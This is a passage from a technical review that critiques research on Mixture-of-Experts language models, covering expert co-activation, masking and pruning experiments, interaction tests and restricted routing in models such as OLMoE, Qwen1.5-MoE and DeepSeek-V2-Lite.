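Their more detailed figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite do not settle this, because they are inconsistent with the definition of the index. In layer 3, six experts have average indices of 0.88, 0.83, 0.80, 0.78, 0.53 and 0.49, which add up to 4.3. These cannot be average routing weights, because routing weights from a softmax add up to 1 over all 64 experts. They could be selection rates, which would add up to 6. If so, the limits on joint rates given earlier mean that the two busiest experts would coincide on at least 71% of questions, even with no special link between them. The figures also have smaller inconsistencies. They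 include expert 17 in layer 19's committee, where the other results have expert 47, and only two of the 14 density ratios for C4 agree with the weights beside them.

To find out what the committees do, Wang and colleagues recorded the tokens that repeatedly activated each member in at least three domains. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, these tokens included question words, "Suppose", question marks, "the", "a" and "in". Technical terms were spread across many experts. They conclude that the committees handle reasoning and syntax, while other experts supply domain knowledge.

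This test favours common words, because a chemical symbol or a biomedical name rarely occurs in three domains. The list is also consistent with a set of experts that handle function words and punctuation. Such experts would be active in every domain, because every domain uses those tokens, but they would not be a common core that serves nearly all tokens. The evidence that they handle reasoning is mainly that they respond to words such as "Which" and "Suppose", which is not evidence that they contribute to the reasoning that follows.

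#### Masking the committee

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the committee affects the output by suppressing its routing weights in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaling the remaining weights and rerunning MMLU.

| Masked layer | Committee members | Their share of weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
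| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Correct answers fell sharply in every layer tested, and the team takes this as evidence that committees are functionally important. Most of the lost correct answers were replaced by missing answers, so the damage may affect the model's ability to answer in the expected form as much as its knowledge or reasoning. This would be expected if the committee consists of the experts that process the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

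With layer 26 masked, only 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, whereas guessing among MMLU's four options would get about 25% right. Lost knowledge alone should not push accuracy that far below guessing. Either the masked model picks wrong options more often than chance, or the scoring counts malformed answers as wrong.

The damage also tends to increase with depth rather than with the committee's share of the weight. Masking four experts with 66.3% of the weight in layer 3 left 17% of answers correct, while masking one expert with 22.1% of the weight in layer 21 left 5% correct. The damage may therefore depend more on which layer the team changed than on which experts they masked.

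Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this by masking random experts or equally busy experts outside the committee. Random experts would be a weak control, because most of the 64 experts in a layer would not have run on a given token anyway. A better control would mask non-committee experts that are in the same layer's top six and have about the same total weight. If masking them did as much damage, the result would show that the model needs the experts it selects, but not that the committee has a special role.

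## Whether experts that fire together work together

A router scores each expert separately, so two experts can have a high co-activation rate however their work is related. They may do the same work, so that either could replace the other. They may do separate work, for example if one makes nouns more probable and the other makes plural endings more probable. Or each expert's work may be useful only alongside the other's. To complete "The capital of Canada is", for example, a later layer might need one expert to supply "capital city" and another to supply "Canada".

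### An interaction test

Switching the two experts off, separately and together, can tell the cases apart. Let $\Delta_A$ be the rise in the model's loss when only expert A is off, $\Delta_B$ the rise when only B is off, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the rise when both are off. The interaction is the difference between the joint rise and the sum of the single ones:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

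Suppose the loss is 2.00 with both experts running.

| Relation between A and B | Loss with A off | Loss with B off | Loss with both off | Sum of single rises | Joint rise | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same work | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 |
| Separate work | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

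If two experts do the same work, removing one barely affects performance, but removing both lowers it substantially. If they do separate work, the drop from removing both is the sum of the individual drops. If each depends on the other, removing either one eliminates their whole benefit, so removing the second causes no further drop. A positive interaction, where the joint drop exceeds that sum, therefore suggests redundancy, and a negative one suggests dependence. Removing experts only one at a time would be misleading, because it would make redundant experts look dispensable and count the benefit of dependent experts twice.

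Even experts that contribute independently can show a positive interaction, because loss is not linear in the model's scores. Suppose the model is choosing between two next tokens, and each expert adds 1 to the correct token's lead in score. The loss is 0.13 with both experts, 0.31 with one and 0.69 with neither. Removing both experts raises the loss by 0.57, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to only 0.37, so the pair looks partly redundant. A fair test needs control pairs with similar single effects that the router also selects for the same token, but whose lift is near the chance level. Only a difference between high-lift pairs and these controls could be attributed to firing together.

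The result also depends on how the experimenter switches an expert off. Setting its output to zero removes its contribution without replacing it, while barring it from selection lets the next-ranked expert take its place. When the experts are in different layers, removing the earlier one can change whether the router selects the later one, so the experimenter has to hold the later selections fixed.

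Nobody appears to have published this test for pairs chosen for their high co-activation. The existing interventions supply parts of it.

### Running the shared expert with and without a partner

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, came close to the test by running Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts. The model has one shared expert and selects 4 of 60 routed experts per token. The team gave the model facts to complete and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most probable next tokens.

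| Experts running | Right answer in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Top-ranked routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared and second-ranked | 4% |
| Shared and top-ranked | 82% |
| Shared and all four routed experts | 85% |

If the contributions added up, the shared and top-ranked experts would reach about 3% together. They reach 82%, which looks like strong dependence. The second-ranked expert can't replace the top-ranked one, so the result depends on which two experts are present.

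The measure may explain part of this. An answer that rises from rank 500 to rank 11 still counts as a failure, so two modest improvements can add up to a sudden success. Removing the shared expert is also a drastic change. *Advancing MoE Efficiency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its inner layer has 5,632 neurons, four times as many as a routed expert's. Without the shared expert, the model loses half of the expert neurons it normally uses for a token, presumably in every layer at once.

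The shared expert runs with every routed expert, so its dependence on a partner cannot explain why particular routed experts fire together. The results for routed experts alone vary between models. Mixtral had the right answer in its top ten 86% of the time with one expert and 90% with its usual two. For OLMoE, the figure was 15–19% with one expert, 81% with three and 83% with four. OLMoE needs several of its small experts, but these figures don't show whether it needs specific combinations.

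Li and colleagues also blocked routed experts in order of importance for a type of fact. They found the 100 most important neurons for each type and ranked the experts by how many of these they contained. The score here is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for a right answer in first place, ½ for second place, and so on. For capital cities it changed as follows:

| Experts blocked | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
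|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Top 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Top 10 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking the top five experts caused a drop of 0.03, and blocking the next five as well caused a further drop of 0.28. The next five may have been compensating for the loss of the first five, or they may matter more for capitals despite their lower rank. Blocking only experts six to ten would have distinguished between these explanations.

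The abstract reports a "76% drop" for OLMoE, but the score fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%. Qwen1.5-MoE lost more on capitals, with a drop of 43%. OLMoE lost more than Qwen1.5-MoE on the four other types of fact in the main results, with drops of 18% to 46% compared with 2% to 19%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen1.5-MoE's greater depth and its shared expert, but the two models differ in many other ways, including their training data.

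### Predicting the effect of removing an expert

Testing many pairs for interactions requires a very large number of removals. Promising pairs would be easier to select if routing statistics could predict how much each expert matters. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics: how often an expert fires, its average routing weight when selected, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They made 60 comparisons, testing each statistic in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

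For each comparison, they took 200 token positions from WikiText-2. At each position, they ranked the experts the router had selected, set the output of the highest-ranked one to zero, and measured the change in next-token loss. They then did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic is a useful guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more.

They report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two removals divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It ranged from −0.13 to +0.22, and none of the 60 comparisons met their criterion for significance. As a control, they ranked the experts by each expert's routing weight on that token. This gave a *d* of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, which they count as significant. They conclude that the sample was large enough to detect an effect and that averages over a whole text cannot predict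 what an expert does for a single token.

The contrast between the two results is weaker than it seems. The largest of the 60 effects, a *d* of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, also passed the main significance test. Engmann and colleagues discarded it because a second test, less sensitive to extreme values, gave *p* = 0.036, above the corrected threshold of 0.0025. But the control had *p* = 0.019 on this second test, above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so the same rule would discard the control's result too.

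Engmann and colleagues also describe the direction of the effects as inconsistent, but this is not true of activation size, where 14 of the 15 effects are positive and the average is about 0.065. If the direction were random and the comparisons independent, at least 14 would be positive about once in 2,000 tries. A weak relation is therefore likely, but it is much too weak to identify the important experts for a given token. Engmann and colleagues claim only that they found no reliable effect, not that the effect is zero.

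#### Removing up to seven of eight experts

They also removed several experts at once in OLMoE, starting with the one with the highest routing weight. This experiment bears more directly on combinations. The average rise in loss over 500 tokens was:

| Layer (counting from 0) | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
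| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the early and middle layers, the model still performs well without seven of its eight selected experts. Engmann and colleagues call this redundancy, which suggests that the remaining expert can substitute for the others. But the results would be the same if all eight experts in the layer contributed little to predicting the next token. Removing the eighth expert too would distinguish between these explanations, because the loss would jump if the experts were substitutes.

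In layer 15, the last layer, the seven successive removals added 0.082, 0.073, 0.059, 0.076, 0.064, 0.049 and 0.028 to the loss. If the experts were substitutes with equal weights, each removal would raise the loss more than the one before, because fewer substitutes would remain. The increases generally shrink instead, but the experts removed later also have smaller routing weights, which could hide some redundancy. To calculate an interaction, we would need to know how much the loss rises when each of the second to eighth experts is removed on its own.

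The averages hide large differences between tokens. Even in layer 15, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 for the median token, but by 2.63 at the 95th percentile. In the purpose-built model of *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removing just one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. An interaction between two experts could also be strong on a few tokens but not show up in the average, so the test should focus on tokens where at least one of the two matters.

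### Pruning experts by their groups

Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning, which permanently removes experts to shrink a model, works mainly because almost any experts can be removed from the early layers without harm. Tang and colleagues' results don't fit this well. Removing a random quarter of the routed experts in DeepSeek-MoE-16B lowered average accuracy on five tests from 0.692 to 0.524, while three informed methods kept it between 0.626 and 0.650.

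The audit could not have detected most of this advantage, because it compared only experts that were already running on the same token. The total damage from pruning an expert also depends on how often it runs. If removing an expert raises the loss by 0.01 each time it would have run, the total damage is 20 times greater for an expert that runs on 20% of tokens than for one that runs on 1%. A usage statistic can therefore guide pruning well even if it does not predict an expert's importance on a given token.

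#### The algorithm

Tang and colleagues pruned experts using the atoms they had found by dictionary learning, and present the results as evidence that the expert groups are real. With $D$ and $R$ as before, their algorithm first gives expert $i$ the score

$$e_i = \sum_a D_{ia} \sum_j R_{aj}$$

The method scores each expert by multiplying its weight in each atom $a$ by that atom's total strength over all the text, then adding up the results. It marks experts that score below a threshold for removal. If too many experts remain, it deletes the least-used atom, recalculates the scores and applies the same threshold, repeating until it has marked enough experts.

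This initial score is nearly the same as the expert's total routing weight because $X \approx DR$, so the sum of row $i$ of $DR$ is close to the sum of row $i$ of $X$. In the earlier example with four experts and two atoms, the atoms' total strengths are 0.9 and 1.2. The four experts' scores are 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.6, which are exactly their total routing weights over the three tokens.

The groups matter only when the algorithm deletes atoms. With a threshold of 0.6, all four experts pass at first. The first atom is used less, so the algorithm deletes it, and the scores become 0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The algorithm then removes expert 1, although expert 4 had the lowest total routing weight. Expert 3 belonged to the same atom as expert 1 but remains because it also belongs to the other atom. The algorithm therefore uses groups to adjust the scores of single experts, not to keep or remove whole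 groups.

#### The results

The strongest competing method in these comparisons was GEM, which removes the experts with the least influence on the output.

| Model | Experts removed | Unpruned | GEM | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 25% | 0.692 | 0.628 | 0.650 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 25% | 0.675 | 0.636 | 0.652 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 50% | 0.692 | 0.529 | 0.552 |

The advantage is about two percentage points in each case. With 75% of the experts removed, the scores on six tests were 0.398 to 0.387, but guessing would score about 0.375, so little ability was left to compare. The published scores have no error margins. The pruned Phi model beat the unpruned one by 0.810 to 0.769 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Since pruning is unlikely to have improved the model, differences of a few points on a single test may be noise.

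Some of the advantage could come from the amount of text used to choose the experts. In their estimate of the resources each method needs, Tang and colleagues allow 604,109 tokens for their method and about 65,536 for competing methods. They should also have run the same algorithm with a dictionary learned from shuffled selections. If this dictionary worked as well, the groups would not be responsible for the improvement. A more direct control would remove a whole group and compare the damage with that from removing equally high-scoring experts from different groups.

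Tang and colleagues also pruned experts by domain. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 5.7% of its original value when they kept the experts relevant to mathematics and pruned others, and by 21.7% when they pruned the mathematics experts instead. The targeted domain was the least affected when its experts were kept and the most affected when they were removed. Pruning for mathematics, physics or computer science moderately affected the other two, while pruning for law or physics had little effect on the other.

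These experts evidently matter more to the model for mathematics than for other subjects, but this doesn't show that they work in groups. Experts that each make a small, separate contribution to mathematics would produce the same results. To show a benefit from grouping, the method would have to outperform a ranking of experts by how often each fires on mathematical text.

### Raising and lowering the weights of selected experts

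Changing the router's scores is milder than pruning an expert, but it can also reveal what the model depends on. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such changes to identify "driver experts", which strongly influence the output. They distinguish these from "domain experts", which fire often and with high certainty in one domain.

To find driver experts, they shifted an expert's router score by a fixed amount and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The shift does not isolate the expert, because raising one routing weight lowers the others. It can also change which experts run. In the four-expert example from the start, adding 1 to expert 4's score of 0.5 would move it ahead of expert 1, whose score is 1.0, so the measured effect would combine the gain of expert 4 with the loss of expert 1.

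Hu and colleagues then multiplied the scores of all the driver experts, or all the domain experts, by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.801 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| Driver experts raised | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| Driver experts lowered | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.750 |
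| Domain experts raised | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| Domain experts lowered | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.804 |

Raising the scores of either set gave the same accuracy to four decimal places in all three models. Lowering them had different effects, so the two sets cannot be identical, and one row of gains is probably a copying error. Multiplying a negative score by 1.2 also makes it more negative, which would reduce that expert's weight instead of increasing it.

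The drops after lowering the driver experts suggest that these experts matter together. But, as with masking the standing committee, a fair comparison would change the same number of other experts with similar routing weights. Testing for interaction also requires the effects of single experts and of whole sets on the same measure, but the study reports the effects of single experts only on next-token probabilities and those of whole sets only on accuracy.

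### Whether an expert's value depends on its companions

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* tests combinations more directly, by keeping an expert the same and changing the others that fire with it. It tests whether the router selects experts that complement one another, with each covering a part of the hidden state that the others miss.

#### The difference-in-differences test

The method first finds, for each expert, the 128 directions that best summarise the hidden states the router sends to it. For a new token and a set of experts $P$, $\rho(P)$ is the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies outside all of the set's directions. An expert $c$ is useful in this sense if adding it reduces the unexplained share. Its novelty is the fraction it removes:

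$$q(c \mid P) = \frac{\rho(P) - \rho(P \cup \{c\})}{\rho(P)}$$

If the experts in $P$ leave 40% of the hidden state unexplained and adding $c$ reduces this to 32%, the novelty of $c$ is 0.2.

A high novelty could just mean that $c$ suits the token well, whatever its companions. The test therefore compares the selected expert $s$ with a rival $r$, the highest-scoring expert that the router did not select. It makes this comparison once with the higher-ranked experts that the router actually chose for the token ($S$), and again with alternative companions that are similarly busy where possible ($W$):

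$$D = \big[q(s \mid S) - q(r \mid S)\big] - \big[q(s \mid W) - q(r \mid W)\big]$$

The second bracket averages over five alternatives. A positive $D$ would mean that the selected expert's lead over its rival is larger with its real companions, as complementarity predicts.

The study calculated $D$ for 39 combinations of model, layer and rank in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. In every case, the selected expert beat its rival, but $D$ was negative, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. For the second-ranked expert in OLMoE's layer 4, the lead was 5.7 percentage points with the real top-ranked expert and 15.4 with alternatives to it, so $D$ was −9.7 points. The experts actually chosen alongside the selected expert already provided much of what it could add.

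Changing an expert and its companions together gives misleading results. All 39 lower-ranked experts looked worse than replacements with similar usage when the companions also changed, but better when the companions stayed the same. A pruning method that ignores companions could therefore mistake a well-chosen expert for a poor one.

#### What a negative result means

The negative $D$ is strong evidence against the idea that selected experts cover separate parts of the hidden state. It is weaker evidence about what the experts do, because the directions come from the experts' inputs. Two experts that often fire together receive many of the same hidden states, so their directions tend to overlap. If they always fired together with similar weights, their directions would be nearly identical, even if one computed dates and the other plurals. The negative $D$ therefore partly reflects the fact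 that the experts fire together.

The alternative companions also fit the token less well and leave more unexplained, so any expert has more to contribute. When the study used only alternatives that left nearly the same amount unexplained as the real companions, $D$ shrank from −9.7 to −1.2 points for the OLMoE example, and the average for DeepSeek-MoE-16B shrank from −5.8 to −1.8. Most of the estimates remained negative, but close matches existed for only 6–8% of the cases. Much of the original effect may come from how well the real companions fit the token rather than from any special relation between the experts.

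#### Effects on the model's predictions

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* acknowledges that experts with overlapping inputs can do different work, and measures their effect on the loss separately. The test starts with only the top-ranked expert in a layer, then adds the rest of the router's original selection in order. Of 39 additions, 24 clearly improved next-token prediction and 15 had no clear effect. The improvements came from 17 of 21 additions in OLMoE and all 3 in Mixtral, but only 4 of 15 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, where the two shared experts ran throughout.

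In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second expert reduced the loss by 0.091, while adding the eighth reduced it by only 0.003. The later experts might contribute less because the earlier ones have already done similar work, or because their routing weights are smaller. Removing the second expert from the full set of eight would help distinguish these explanations. If removing it raised the loss by much less than 0.091, the six experts added after it would be making up for part of its contribution.

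The study also replaced experts instead of removing them. In seven of nine layers, replacing the top-ranked expert did more damage than replacing all the lower-ranked ones together. The exceptions were OLMoE's layers 8 and 16, where replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more damage. Testing whether the top-ranked expert interacts with the lower-ranked ones would also require measuring the damage from replacing all of them at once.

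The researchers also trained two kinds of small model with the same amount of computation per token. The first selected one of four experts for each token, and the second selected two of eight experts, each half as wide. The second had a lower loss with all three random seeds, averaging 5.124 compared with 5.225. This supports using two small experts instead of one large one. However, the second model can choose from 28 pairs, while the first can choose from only four experts, so the gain could come from this flexibility even if the experts in each pair do entirely separate work.

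The same design could test whether experts that fire together work together if it measured loss instead of geometric novelty. It would compare how much the selected expert and its rival each reduce the loss, both with the real companions and with alternatives. If the selected expert's lead over its rival were larger with the real companions, it would be useful partly because of them.

### Restricting which experts can fire together

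If experts that often fire together also work together, a model should perform better when it pairs them with each other than when it pairs them with other experts. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although their aim was to reduce communication between processors.

They first counted how often each pair of experts in a layer fired together. They then changed the selection rule. The router still chooses the top-ranked expert freely, but it has to take the others from a list of that expert's most frequent partners. As a control, they also tried lists of random partners. They fine-tuned LLaMA-MoE, which selects 2 of 8 experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE under each rule, using small sets of instructions and answers. Their scores on ten tests give these averages:

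| Partners allowed | LLaMA-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Any expert | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Most frequent partners | 57.1% | 61.8% |
| Random partners | 56.0% | 60.3% |

Restricting the experts to their frequent partners did not reduce accuracy, so these models do not need most of their possible expert combinations. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model could work with a few hundred paths. The restricted models did slightly better than with free selection, but the gains are too small to mean much. With random partners, the models did 1.1 and 1.5 points worse than with frequent ones.

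That difference is consistent with frequent partners working together, but the random lists would do worse even if every expert worked alone. The router tends to score an expert and its frequent partners highly on the same tokens, so a list of frequent partners lets it keep most of its usual choices. A random list often forces it to use experts that suit the token poorly. The fine-tuning was also brief, so the experts had little time to adapt to new partners.

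The lists also rank partners by raw counts, not by lift. A stricter control would replace each frequent partner with an expert that is used as often and has a similar router score on the token, but has low lift with the top-ranked expert. If accuracy still fell, the combination of experts would matter, not just their individual quality.
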